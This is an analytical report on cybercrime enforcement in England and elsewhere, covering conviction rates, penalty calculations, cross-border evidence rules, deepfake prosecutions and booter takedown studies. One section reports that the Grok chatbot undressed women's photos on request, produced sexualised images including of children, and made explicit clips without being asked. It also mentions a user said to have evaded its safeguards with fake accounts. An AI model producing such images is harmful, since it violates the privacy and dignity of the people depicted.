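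Difficult cases seem to do worse in court. In the CPS figures for 2025, the City of London Police, which specialises in fraud, had the lowest conviction rate of any force, at 74.4%. Its cases took an average of 447 days from charge to completion, compared with 166 in Cumbria. Fraud is a likely explanation but not a certain one, because the force also handles ordinary crime in the financial district. When a case doesn't finish in the year prosecutors bring it, any conviction is counted in a later year. At the end of 2025, the CPS had 207,439 prosecutions still open.

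Many people convicted under the Computer Misuse Act are not hackers in the usual sense. The Register describes a former Harrods IT worker who took his work laptop to a computer shop to have it removed from the company's network, and a bank clerk who passed customers' details to her boyfriend. Both pleaded guilty. Their employers knew who they were, so nobody had to trace an anonymous account. A journalist chose these examples, so they are not a random sample, but they are what we would expect if easy cases crowd out hard ones. They also differ from the prosecution of a critic, since a bank's customers have a real interest in keeping their details private.

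Sentences are light. Of the 45 people convicted in 2018, nine went into custody, twelve received suspended sentences, fifteen received community sentences and three were discharged on condition that they did not reoffend. Another 51 people accepted a police caution instead of going to court. Over the previous decade, prison terms were most often six to nine months or 18 months to two years.

Serious cases can still end in prison. In the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Flowers and Jubair Sentencing remarks* (2026), the judge told two young hackers that he had "no alternative" to immediate custody despite their age and neurodiversity. He also noted that the Computer Misuse Act has no sentencing guidelines of its own, which makes penalties harder to predict.

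### The expected penalty for one hacking incident

These figures allow a rough version of Becker's calculation. In 2018 there were 45 convictions for 17,900 reported incidents:

45 ÷ 17,900 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

If every convicted person had spent a year in prison, the expected penalty would have been 0.25% of 365 days, or about 22 hours per reported incident. An attacker who thought only about prison would have weighed that against the gain from breaking into an account.

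That figure is far too high, because only nine people went into custody. If each served a full year, it would fall to 4.4 hours. Prisoners at the time were normally released halfway through their sentences, so if each was sentenced to a year, it would be 2.2 hours.

The calculation so far also covers only reported incidents. *Countering the Cyber Enforcement Gap*, by Peters and Jordan, cites an official estimate of over 1.2 million computer misuse offences in England and Wales in the year to March 2018. That estimate includes viruses as well as hacking, so unreported incidents don't account for all of the difference between it and the 17,900. Dividing by 1.2 million gives an expected time in prison of about two minutes per offence.

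| Assumptions for 2018 | Expected prison time per incident |
|---|---|
| All 45 convicts serve a year; reported incidents only | 22 hours |
| Only the 9 in custody serve a year; reported incidents only | 4.4 hours |
| The 9 serve six months each; reported incidents only | 2.2 hours |
| The 9 serve six months each; all 1.2 million estimated incidents | 2 minutes |

Repeat offending raises a hacker's chance of eventually being convicted. One hacker may be responsible for hundreds of incidents, and the reporting centre sometimes sends a police force a single file that links hundreds of offences to the same suspects. By Stigler's formula for repeated offences, someone behind 100 reported incidents, each with a 0.25% chance of conviction, would have a 22% chance of being convicted at some point. The expected penalty per incident would not change, but people deciding whether to become hackers presumably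 care about the risk over a whole career. If the conviction rate is based on all 1.2 million estimated incidents instead of only reported ones, the chance of conviction after 100 incidents is under 0.4%.

The average also combines offenders in Britain with those abroad. RPC thought that most hacking reported in Britain probably came from abroad. If 80% of the 17,900 reported incidents did, and all 45 people convicted lived in Britain, the conviction rate per reported incident would be zero for foreign offenders and 1.3% for domestic ones, several times the national average.

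Prison figures leave out many of the people who were caught, including the 51 who accepted cautions and those who received suspended or community sentences. In total, the authorities prosecuted or cautioned 102 people, equal to 0.57% of reported incidents. If Nagin is right that most of the deterrent effect comes from arrest itself, this figure, though still small, matters more than the 0.05% for prison.

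A later change in the law makes the first line of the table even less realistic. The Law Gazette reports that since March 2026 judges in England and Wales have had to suspend sentences of twelve months or less unless the circumstances are exceptional, so someone sentenced to one year would now normally serve none of it. The same rule covers England's offence of creating a fake intimate image, which has a six-month maximum. The expected prison time for that offence is therefore close to zero whatever the police do, and any deterrence will have to come from arrest, a criminal record and disgrace.

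The expected penalty for fraud was also small. Even if each of the 5,530 fraud charges had led to a conviction and a full year in prison, it would have been about half a day per incident in the survey. ONS found that 70% of victims who lost money lost less than £250. The typical offence would not be worth committing only if the fraudster valued half a day of freedom at more than the victim's loss.

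### Other countries

Outside England and Wales, data are much scarcer. Peters and Jordan report a 2013 United Nations survey in which most of the nearly 70 participating governments could not supply cybercrime enforcement statistics. Only six countries, mostly European, could calculate how many suspects they had identified per offence. The average was about 25 suspects per 100 recorded offences of illegal access, computer fraud and forgery. One Eastern European country could track offences through to conviction, and its conviction rate was below 10%.

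Police in England and Wales identified a suspect in about 1,000 computer misuse cases in the year to March 2025, or roughly two for every 100 recorded offences. The six countries' rate was twelve times as high, but this doesn't mean they were twelve times better at catching hackers, because the rate depends heavily on what the police record. For crimes without a direct victim, such as drug possession, officers in England need only record an offence once they have evidence of each element. The bar is lower for crimes with a victim. In the year to March 2025, the charge rate was 12.4% for the first group and 6.3% for the second, and the Home Office attributes part of the gap to this rule. Similarly, a country whose police record a hacking complaint only after finding a suspect will have a high clearance rate and few recorded hacking offences.

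The usual estimate for the United States is that fewer than 1% of cyber incidents lead to an arrest. Third Way, a Washington think tank, calculated this by dividing the number of arrests that the Justice Department, the FBI and the Secret Service made for computer crime by the number of incidents reported to the FBI. Peters, who cites the estimate, works for Third Way and helps run its campaign for stronger enforcement. Leaving out arrests by state and local police makes the rate too low, while leaving out unreported incidents makes it too high. The second error is probably larger, because the FBI believes that reports represent only a "fraction" of the crimes. The estimate also doesn't show how many arrests led to convictions.

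The widest differences between countries' figures come from how they define cybercrime. The Budapest Convention covers attacks on computer systems, computer fraud and forgery, some illegal content and copyright offences. One government may publish figures only for attacks on computer systems and another for all of these offences, and some national laws add libel or false news. A rise in cybercrime convictions could therefore mean that the police have become better at catching hackers or that they have begun to arrest government critics. Peters and Jordan observe that leaders who have made cybercrime a priority have often used the effort against journalists and opposition figures.

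The choice of cases can also make one agency look a hundred times more productive than another. In the English table, fraud and computer misuse already differ by a factor of 90. An anti-fraud agency might raid a house where twenty young men are running romance scams. Their phones are full of messages to victims, and most plead guilty to a minor charge in return for a short sentence or a fine. The agency could gain twenty convictions in a few weeks and repeat the raid elsewhere. The men have committed real crimes, but the organisers who supplied the scripts and bank accounts may be in another city.

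By contrast, the gang behind the Carbanak malware attacked more than 100 financial institutions in over 40 countries and caused losses of more than €1 billion. The investigation took years and needed the Spanish police, Europol, the FBI, authorities in Romania, Moldova, Belarus and Taiwan, and several private security companies. It ended in March 2018 with the arrest of one suspected leader in Spain. A table of cybercrime arrests would count this case as one arrest and the raid as twenty.

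A fair comparison of two countries requires knowing what each convicted person did, how many pleaded guilty and how much harm the crimes caused. Few governments publish any of this. According to Peters and Jordan, experts in countries including Nigeria and Britain doubt whether their police can carry out the necessary investigations, so this concern is not confined to poor countries.

### Low certainty is not proof that the law fails

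Every estimate of the chance of punishment for hacking is low, whether it is 0.25% of reports or a few thousandths of a percent of incidents. The data contain large errors, but correcting all of them would not raise the chance to 10%.

The law may still deter people despite the low conviction rate. Enforcement statistics cover people who committed an offence, so they leave out anyone the law deterred. Suppose that without any hacking law there would have been 40,000 reports in 2018 instead of 17,900. The law would then have prevented more than half of all hacking, but the courts would still have convicted 45 people and p would still be 0.25%, the same figures as if the law had prevented nothing.

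There is also a selection effect. A student who would leave traces may decide not to offend, while a professional who knows how to hide carries on. The remaining offenders are then unusually hard to catch, so the police's results look poor partly because the threat of punishment deterred others. This effect can't explain most of the gap, since many careless offenders evidently remain, but it means that a low p among active hackers understates the risk to an amateur.

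Trends over time also do not show whether the threat of punishment deters cybercrime. The crime survey found 54% fewer computer misuse incidents in the year to June 2026 than in the year to March 2017, although prosecutions stayed rare throughout. Better security software is a more likely cause of the fall than fear of the courts. Over the same period, fraud rose by 34%, from about 3.4 million incidents to 4.5 million. If some offenders moved from hacking to fraud, they moved to the crime where police charge a larger share of cases, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were choosing the crime with the lower expected penalty. The survey cannot show whether the same people committed both crimes, and fraud may have risen because it became more profitable.

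The figures provide equally little evidence about the discretion hypothesis. The police charged 61 of 55,576 offences, mostly choosing those whose reports contained a usable lead, such as a bank account number or a named colleague. That is a reasonable ground for choosing. Testing whether officials also choose for political reasons requires looking at who the defendants were and what they had done.

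## Why cybercrime cases fail for lack of evidence, and what AI changes

Most hacking cases that police in England and Wales close have no suspect, and lack of evidence is the main reason they drop the others. To win a conviction, investigators and prosecutors have to preserve the data, find the account holder, get records from the platform, tie a person to the device, show how the content was made, satisfy the court's rules of evidence and prove intent. A case has to survive all seven steps, so if each step worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 21% of cases would end in a conviction.

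### Finding the account before the logs disappear

When someone posts a fake nude, the platform usually has the phone number or email address behind the account and the IP address, a number that identifies the internet connection. An internet provider can match the IP address and the time it was used to a customer. Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026), a survey by the European Union's agencies for police and prosecutors, found that police most wanted connection logs, phone numbers and the IP addresses used at registration.

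Companies eventually delete these logs, and the EU has no common rule on how long they must keep them. Suppose someone posts a fake nude of Ana, who reports it three weeks later. An officer starts on the case four weeks after that and writes to the platform, which takes 60 days to reply with an IP address. If the internet provider deletes its logs after 90 days, they are already gone, because 109 days have passed since the post. The officer could not have asked the provider to save the logs earlier, because only the platform's reply showed which provider it was. A reply within ten days would have left a month to request the logs.

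Even when police get a quick answer, it can identify the wrong person. Mobile networks let many customers share one IP address at the same time, so a small error in the time can lead police to a stranger. Britain's interception commissioner, who then supervised police use of such data, described in his report for 2016 how mistakes with IP addresses led officers to arrest innocent people in child abuse investigations. Careful offenders also use a virtual private network (VPN), which replaces their IP address with its own. Police then have to ask the VPN company who was using that address, and the company may keep no logs.

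### Asking a company in another country

South Korean police sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messaging services and platforms and received answers to about 15,466, or 58%, according to The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*. The newspaper gave no period for these totals. One investigation may need several requests, so the 42% of requests that went unanswered does not mean that 42% of cases failed for this reason. An answer may also contain nothing more useful than a disposable email address.

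European police do better, at least with the largest companies. Europol and Eurojust's *Factsheet on the Status of Electronic Evidence* reports that 76% of EU requests succeeded in 2024, up from 58% in 2018, even though the number of requests rose 3.5-fold to 303,289. If every other step stayed the same, that improvement would produce 31% more convictions. The figures cover eight companies, including Google, Meta and TikTok but not X or Telegram, so the success rate across all companies is probably lower. Success rates also ranged from 42% to 92% between member states. All of them sent requests to the same eight companies, so part of the gap probably comes from how officers write their requests.

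These are mostly direct requests, which a foreign company often has no legal duty to answer, so the response often depends on the company's own policy. Telegram long had a reputation for ignoring the police. In September 2024, a month after French police arrested its founder, Pavel Durov, Telegram announced that it would answer valid legal requests by handing over the IP addresses and phone numbers of users who broke its rules.

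If a company refuses, or if police want the content of messages, they usually need mutual legal assistance, in which one government collects evidence for another. A detective's request goes to a prosecutor and then to the justice ministry, which sends it to its foreign counterpart. A prosecutor there may have to persuade a judge to order the company to hand over the data, which then come back by the same route. In 2013 a review group appointed by the US president estimated that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. In Ana's case the logs would have disappeared long before then. Prosecutors and judges in the Europol and Eurojust survey called formal cooperation their most reliable source of evidence, but they and the police complained that it was slow.

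Several treaties and laws are meant to shorten the process. The table shows which crimes they cover, which determines whether they are useful in deepfake cases.

| Route | Crimes covered | Time limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | Any crime with electronic evidence | Member states save data for at least 60 days while a formal request follows | In force since 2004 |
| Second Additional Protocol to the convention | The same | About 30 days for a company to identify a subscriber | Europol and Eurojust expected it to start in August 2026 |
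| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Any crime, for data that identify a user; for message content, mostly crimes with a maximum of at least 3 years | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | Applies since 18 August 2026, except in Denmark |
| UK–US data access agreement | Crimes with a maximum of at least 3 years | Set in each order | In force since October 2022 |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Its own list of offences, and any crime with a maximum of at least 4 years | None for most requests | Takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification |

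The Budapest Convention's most useful tool for a case like Ana's is quick preservation. Each member country runs a 24-hour contact point, which police can ask to have data saved before they finish the paperwork to obtain it. South Korea had not joined, despite an invitation from the Council of Europe in 2023. Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, wants it to join and to open liaison offices in the countries where the big platforms are based. Membership would speed up requests to other members, such as the United States, but would help little with a messaging service run from a country outside the treaty.

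The EU's new rules go further by letting a prosecutor or judge in one member state send an order straight to a company in another. Authorities can also order a company to preserve data for up to 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension (McCann FitzGerald, *E-Evidence Regulation*). A companion directive requires companies offering services in the EU to name an office or representative there to receive these orders (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026). An American company with European users can therefore no longer ask the police to go through Washington, and it risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover if it disobeys an order.

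The EU's e-evidence rules had a poor start. In March 2026 the European Commission sent formal notices to 22 member states that had not reported putting the directive fully into national law, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's E-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August*. On the day the regulation began to apply, Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) described significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other states. The unfinished IT system for sending orders is a smaller problem because authorities may use other means until it works, according to Conventus Law's *EU e-Evidence Day One Is Approaching*. In the Europol and Eurojust survey, 40% of police officers were "not at all familiar" with the new rules and 8% were very familiar.

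American law also restricts what US companies may give to foreign authorities, particularly the content of messages. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Digital Evidence in Europe* urges the EU and the United States to resume talks on an agreement that would remove the conflict between their laws. This conflict may matter less for deepfakes posted by strangers, because the police mostly need a name and an IP address.

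The UN convention would extend cooperation to many countries outside the Budapest system. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it drew 72 signatories, including the EU, at a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States, home to most of the large platforms, did not sign. Ratification takes much longer than signing. The Budapest Convention needed only five ratifications and still took more than two and a half years to come into force.

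### Longer sentences open more doors

The thresholds in the table mean that the maximum sentence affects which evidence the police can get. England's maximum for making a fake nude of an adult is six months, so a British detective investigating one cannot use the fast agreement with the United States. The detective could use it if the picture showed a child, because the maximum for making indecent images of children is ten years.

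Access to evidence is a better argument for a longer maximum sentence than deterrence is. But a legislature can get that access without longer sentences by exempting an offence from the sentence threshold, as the EU did for some online crimes.

The thresholds work the same way for laws against speech. Human Rights Watch and other groups object that a government that punishes criticism with five years in prison could use the UN convention to request a critic's emails from abroad. The treaty lets a country refuse if it has substantial grounds for believing that the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions. How well that protects critics will depend on who reads the requests. Companies sometimes protect critics informally by refusing requests, so an answer rate of 100% would not be a good target in every country. The official percentages combine refusals that protected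 journalists with those that protected blackmailers.

### The Grok cases in Britain

At the end of 2025, users of X discovered that Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the platform, would edit a woman's photo to undress her if they replied to her post with a request such as "put her in a bikini". Computer Weekly's *Lucie Audibert, solicitor in MP Jess Asato's Grok case* reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that depicted children. Jess Davies, a broadcaster and campaigner whom users targeted, describes those days in *Grok deepfakes* (2026).

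Months later, police had failed to identify or prosecute suspects in several of these cases, including hers. IBTimes UK's *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice as X Fails To Hand Over* (2026) gives three reasons: investigators could not trace anonymous users, X did not supply the information, and some suspects were overseas. The article relies largely on victims' accounts, and there is no public count of how many investigations stalled or succeeded. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) gives the same reasons but draws on the first article, so it adds little independent support.

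Brexit may have made it harder for British police to get user details from X, because the company that provides X to British users, X Internet Unlimited Company, is in Dublin. A French prosecutor can now order a company in Ireland to hand over a user's details within ten days, provided that both countries have put the rules in place, but British police can't do this because the United Kingdom is outside the scheme.

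The offence of creating a fake intimate image came into force only on 6 February 2026, after most of the Grok images had appeared. For earlier images, police had to rely on older offences, chiefly sharing an intimate image without consent. Grok's own account often posted the picture, so a defendant could argue that he had only requested it, not shared it. It is also debatable whether a picture of a woman in a bikini counts as intimate under English law.

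The episode barely appears in official records. When asked how many deepfake cases it had handled since June 2025, Cleveland Police (2026) replied that it held no information because it had no crime type for deepfakes, but would have one from 6 February. Greater Manchester Police searched its sexual offences between 1 December and 13 January for the keyword "AI" and found nothing about Grok or X. North Yorkshire Police found no crimes that mentioned Grok. Avon and Somerset Police's *Offences mentioning GROK august 2025- 13 January 2026* (2026) reports one match, which was a typing error for "from".

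People may have complained despite these zeros. An officer may have recorded a report as harassment, or written "a fake picture" without naming the tool, and Avon and Somerset Police warned that keyword searches mislead for this reason. As a result, nobody can compare the months before the new offence with the months after it, and any rise in recorded deepfake offences during 2026 will partly reflect the new category. The think tank RUSI, in *Grok, Nudification and Addressing Online Harms to Women and Girls*, argues more generally that police data understate online abuse of women, and that forces have not made digital investigation a core part of their response to it.

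Some victims have stopped waiting for the police to identify a user. The Labour MP Jess Asato is suing xAI for damages, which avoids the identification problem because Grok's maker is known. Ofcom, the communications regulator, is also pursuing a company rather than its users. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) examines whether X failed in its duties to protect users from illegal content. The case opened on 12 January and was still open in mid-October.

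### From the account to the person

The name on an internet contract does not prove who was using the computer. In 2003 a London jury acquitted Aaron Caffrey, a teenager accused of a 2001 denial-of-service attack that disrupted the Port of Houston in Texas. The attack came from his computer, but he said that intruders had taken control of it. The prosecution's expert found no trace of an intrusion. Caffrey said the malicious program could have deleted itself, and the jury could not rule this out. Lawyers have since called this argument the Trojan defence. It usually fails, because investigators can compare the time of the attack with the user's other activity, such as messages to friends.

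That kind of comparison requires the device and someone to examine it. Examiners first copy the contents and calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the copy, so a court can check the evidence is intact. Then they search for the source photo, the finished image and the app. The suspect may refuse to reveal the password. In England, that refusal is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, four times the maximum for making the fake nude.

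Forensic laboratories have long queues even in rich countries. In 2022 the police inspectorate for England and Wales found more than 25,000 devices waiting for examination. In India, the India Justice Report for 2025 found about half of the posts in forensic laboratories vacant. That figure covers all forensic science, including DNA and drugs, so the rate for phone examiners may be different. But a laboratory with half its posts vacant is likely to start with serious crimes such as murder and leave fake nude cases until last.

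Britain's first conviction under the new creation offence, in June 2026, avoided most of these obstacles. Because of an earlier conviction, the man's phone carried monitoring software, which showed that he was viewing sexual material of people who seemed under age. Investigators then found that he had uploaded photos of women and a child to an AI platform, as Computer Weekly reports. Nobody had to trace an account or write to a foreign company. The case shows that the offence can lead to a conviction, but we learn little from it about how police would catch an anonymous offender.

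### Proving that an image is fake, or that it is real

In some deepfake cases, prosecutors have to prove how someone made the image. A related problem led to the Goyang acquittal, where prosecutors could not prove that the women in the AI-made nudes were real. Australia's offence avoids part of the problem by treating genuine and AI-made material alike, so a sender cannot escape liability by claiming that a picture is authentic.

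Some generators attach provenance data to an image, recording which tool made it and when. Offenders often strip this data out, according to Romero-Moreno's *The enforced technical mandate*, a 2026 law article on deepfake fraud. Taking a screenshot also removes it. Investigators then have to rely on detection software, which looks for statistical traces that generators leave behind.

Detectors do much worse on the fakes people encounter than on the collections developers use for training. In Facebook's 2020 detection contest, the winning program classified 65% of unfamiliar videos correctly, where guessing would have scored 50%. A later benchmark, *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, collected fakes that were circulating online in 2024. On a standard measure of accuracy, leading open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower on it than on older tests. Commercial products did better but did not match human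 forensic analysts, whom the researchers expected to be right about 90% of the time. Generators and detectors have both changed since then, so the exact figures are out of date, but detectors probably still do worse on unfamiliar fakes because new generators keep appearing.

Even with a detector that is 90% accurate on both real and fake images, the share of alarms that are right depends on how many of the images are fake. Suppose a platform scans 1,000 images, of which 10 are fake. The detector will flag 9 of the fakes and 99 real images, so only 8% of the flagged images will be fake. If a court instead examines 100 disputed images, half of them fake, the detector will flag 45 fakes and 5 real images, and 90% of its alarms will be right. The detector is therefore much more useful as one piece of evidence in a dispute than as a way to search for crimes, but a one-in-ten error rate is still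 far too high to convict someone on that evidence alone.

Deepfakes also make it easier to deny genuine recordings, an effect the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend" in 2019. In 2023, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers declined to admit that Elon Musk had made certain recorded statements about the safety of the company's cars, arguing that he was a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge called the argument "deeply troubling" and ordered Musk to answer questions under oath. Such a claim usually fails if a witness was in the room or other copies exist. A voice message that only the victim received is much harder to authenticate.

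Fabricated evidence has also reached the courts. In September 2025 a California judge threw out a civil case, Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a witness. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence* (2026) reports that a Derbyshire officer is under investigation and has been off frontline duties since the allegation. If the allegation proves true, defence lawyers will be able to cite the case for years when they question digital evidence.

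### What a court will admit

Under the US federal rules of evidence, a party who wants to show a video to the jury needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find it genuine, such as a witness who recognises the voice. The jury then decides whether it is genuine. This standard was sensible when forging a video took a film studio, but AI has made forgery easier.

The committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. When no expert testifies about a machine's output, such as a program's estimate that two faces match, the rule would require that output to meet the same test of reliability as an expert's opinion. It would therefore limit the use of deepfake detectors in court, but it would do nothing about deepfakes themselves. Under the normal timetable, it could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

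The committee drafted a separate amendment for deepfakes, Rule 901(c), but kept it in reserve instead of publishing it, partly because judges had so far seen few such disputes and were coping with the existing rules. Under the draft, a party who called an item a deepfake would first have to produce enough evidence for a jury to agree. Only then would the other side have to show that the item was more likely genuine than not. The first requirement is meant to stop lawyers from calling every recording a deepfake.

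English courts have the opposite problem of trusting computers too much. Since 1999 they have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. More than 900 sub-postmasters, the people who run local post offices, were convicted in cases that used data from a faulty accounting system called Horizon. The Ministry of Justice began reviewing the presumption in January 2025. Courts would repeat the mistake if they made a similar presumption about an AI tool that labels images as fake.

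Investigators' methods can also cause a case to fail. After the FBI took over Playpen, a hidden website for child abuse images, it used secret software to find visitors' real IP addresses. Lawyers for one defendant, Jay Michaud, asked to see the code, and the judge excluded the evidence when the government refused. In 2017 prosecutors dropped the charges to keep the software secret. They won many other Playpen cases with the same tool, so such failures are unusual, but they tend to occur in cases against offenders who hide well enough that investigators need secret tools to find them.

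### Showing what the user meant

For most of the new offences, prosecutors also have to prove a state of mind. Prompts help a great deal because they record, in the user's own words, what he wanted. *Grok around and find out. Or not*, by the barrister Mariya Peykova, collects examples, including a request to replace a woman's outfit "with dental floss". A user who typed that could hardly claim he meant to make an innocent picture.

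AI also gives defendants a new excuse, that the tool did more than they asked. In August 2025, a reporter for The Verge found that Grok's video tool produced topless clips of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. A defendant whose mild prompt produced an explicit result could say the same thing happened to him. The excuse is weaker if he saved the result, and weaker still if he sent it to friends.

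Cho told a forum in Seoul that many young suspects say they did not realise that making deepfakes was a serious offence. Ignorance of the law is rarely a defence, so the claim seldom prevents a conviction, though it may lead to a lighter sentence. Suspects have a reason to make the claim after arrest, so it is weaker evidence of what they knew beforehand than the government's 2024 survey of pupils, in which most called making deepfakes a crime.

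### What becomes easier

Makers of sexual deepfakes often know their victims, so the source photo can be a clue to who made the fake. If the fake nude of Ana uses a holiday picture that she shared with only 40 friends, the police have 40 possible suspects before they contact any platform. Asking her who has been behaving oddly might cut the list to three.

AI companies also keep records that a hacker's tools do not. A hosted image generator can log the account, the uploaded photo, the prompt and the time. In an American harassment case, the FBI obtained a search warrant for the Grok prompts of a man who, according to its affidavit, made more than 200 sexual videos of a woman he knew. American police can serve a warrant on an American company without using any of the treaties discussed above. The police already had a suspect, so the logs were evidence of what he had done rather than a way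 to find him.

Logs can also start an investigation. US law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material they find to a national clearing house. In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man whom police had already arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors, as Geo News' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualised 'deepfakes'* (2026) reports. IBTimes UK's *xAI Sues Grok User Already Charged with CSAM* (2026) adds that reports about him had helped trigger the criminal investigation, and that xAI accuses him of using fake accounts to get around its safeguards. The company was facing lawsuits over Grok and had an interest in blaming a user. No court has tested its allegations yet, but if its account is right, it connected the accounts to one person despite the false names.

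No company keeps logs of a model that runs on the user's own computer. Free image models of this kind are widely available, and an offender who fears the records of a commercial service can switch to one. The police then need the device itself, which has to wait in the laboratory queue. Fraud with a cloned voice is even harder to investigate, because the money moves faster than investigators' requests for records. *Artificial Intelligence and Weaponized Illusions* describes how criminals imitated a German executive's voice in 2019 and persuaded the head of a British subsidiary to send €220,000 to Hungary. The money then went to Mexico and other places. In a $35 million fraud the following year, investigators in the United Arab Emirates traced about $400,000, or just over 1%, to two American bank accounts.

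When a commercial AI service keeps logs, they record the account details, prompt and time for a user who requests a video mocking a president, just as they do for a blackmailer. If making that video is a crime, the logs will give investigators nearly all the evidence they need.

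## Measured effects of arrests, sentences and takedowns on online attacks

The best count of online offences that doesn't depend on victims' reports covers attacks from booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks for about $10 to $20 a month. Most customers seem to be young gamers who want to knock an opponent's home connection offline for a few minutes.

Weekly counts of these attacks go back to 2014, and police in several countries have acted against booters on known dates. Researchers can therefore check whether attacks fell after an arrest, a sentence or a seizure, and how soon they rose again.

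### How researchers count attacks

Many booters bounce their attacks off other people's servers. The booter sends a server a short request with the victim's address forged as the return address, and the server sends a much longer reply to the victim. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre runs about 100 decoy machines that look like suitable servers. When a booter tries to use one, the decoy records the victim's address and the time but doesn't pass on the attack. The researchers count an attack if a decoy receives more than five packets for the same victim, and they treat it as over after 15 minutes without further packets.

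*Booting the Booters*, a 2019 paper by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, combined these counts with the running totals that booters display on their websites to attract customers. A booter could invent its total, and one had evidently started its counter at 150,000. But the totals of the ten busiest booters looked like real data in statistical tests, and they showed large drops in attacks at the same times as the decoys did.

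The researchers used a method called an interrupted time series. They fitted a curve to the weekly attacks between June 2016 and April 2019 and looked for periods that fell well below it. In simplified form, the curve is:

log(expected attacks in a week) = constant + 0.010 × week number + month effect + event effect

The 0.010 means that attacks grew by about 1% a week, a rate that doubles them in about 70 weeks. The event effect for an FBI operation in December 2018 was −0.393. Since e^(−0.393) is 0.675, attacks were about 32% below the number the curve predicted. Comparing the count with the curve is better than comparing it with the previous month, because attacks rise and fall with school holidays and growth can hide a drop.

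The method has no control group, so anything else that happened in the same weeks could explain a drop in attacks. Collier and colleagues also found the significant drops first, then matched them to events in the news and chose the length of each effect to fit the data. Their timeline has about a dozen police, court and market events in less than three years, so a random dip would often occur close to one of them. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the reported margins of error.

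In the decoy data, a change of technique can also look like a fall in crime. From March 2019 the booters' own totals grew again while the decoys' count stayed fairly flat. The researchers think that booters were moving to networks of hijacked computers, which attack the victim directly and which the decoys cannot detect. Leaked records from one large booter, Webstresser, show that the decoys had recorded 97% of its attacks by three common methods but only a third of its attacks overall.

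Differences between countries are some evidence that arrests, sentences and takedowns affected attacks. When police closed Webstresser, attacks fell significantly in the United States, France, Germany and Poland, but not in Russia, where booter operators have little reason to fear extradition. Attacks also did not fall significantly in Britain, even though police made one of the arrests there.

### Sentences, seizures and a phone call

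Five events coincided with a significant worldwide drop in attacks. The table's last column shows each drop averaged over a year, calculated by multiplying its size by its length in weeks and dividing by 52.

| Event | What happened | Fall in attacks | Duration | Fall spread over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums, October 2016 | A large hacking forum closed its booter market | 30% | 13 weeks | 8% |
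| vDOS, December 2017 | A British court gave a 19-year-old a suspended sentence for offences linked to this booter | 24% | 3 weeks | 1% |
| Webstresser, April 2018 | Police seized the site and arrested its alleged administrators | 21% | 3 weeks | 1% |
| Mirai, October 2018 | A US court sentenced a man who had used this network of hijacked devices against a university | 40% | 8 weeks | 6% |
| FBI operation, December 2018 | The FBI seized 15 domain names and arrested three operators | 32% | 10 weeks | 6% |

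The longest effect followed a phone call from an FBI agent to the owner of Hack Forums, who then removed the section where booters advertised and customers compared them. Attacks in Britain and France fell by about half for 15 weeks. The call presumably persuaded the owner because selling attacks was a crime, but nobody had to prove a case against the forum.

The seizures of December 2018 took seven booters offline at once, including two of the three largest. The earlier closure of Webstresser removed only the largest booter at the time, and the market recovered within a few weeks. When several booters close together, their customers have fewer places to go and can overwhelm the small services that remain. But one of the booters closed in December was back in March under a similar name, and the only one of the three largest to survive ended up with about 60% of the market. A separate team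 that studied the same operation with data from internet providers also found a fall in attacks, but a smaller one.

Police action can also provoke offenders. Dutch police had led the case against Webstresser, and for four weeks afterwards attacks on the Netherlands were 146% above the expected level. Collier and colleagues attribute the increase to reprisals.

The two sentences in the table are weak evidence for deterrence when compared with the others. The longest custodial sentence on the researchers' list was 24 months, later cut to 21, for a British teenager whose booter had launched 1.7 million attacks, and no detectable drop in attacks followed. After the vDOS defendant, also a British teenager, got a suspended sentence, attacks on Russia fell by 37% while attacks on the United States barely changed. It is hard to see why that sentence would deter people who attack Russian targets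 more than people who attack American ones. The Mirai defendant received six months of home confinement, community service and an order to pay $8.6 million, but other disruptions to the market happened around the same time, so the effect of the sentence is hard to isolate. Collier and colleagues concluded that publicised court cases had no consistent effect on attacks.

None of these events created a new offence or raised a maximum sentence, since selling and buying attacks was already illegal in most countries. The studies therefore measure the effects of enforcing existing laws. The booter laws seem to have been useful mainly because they allowed police to seize websites and gave companies a reason to cooperate. Neither the deterrence hypothesis nor the discretion hypothesis fully covers this, because seizing a website can reduce offending even if no customer fears prison.

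Private companies have also acted against booters, as when PayPal shut accounts linked to them. According to a study cited by Collier and colleagues, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin, though vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators.

### Warning the customers

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning that denial-of-service attacks are illegal, which were shown to people in the country who searched for terms related to booters. Attacks on Britain had been growing through 2017, but during the campaign the slope of their trend fell from 3.2 to −0.1, while the slope for attacks on the United States rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Attacks on Britain began growing again a few months after the adverts ended.

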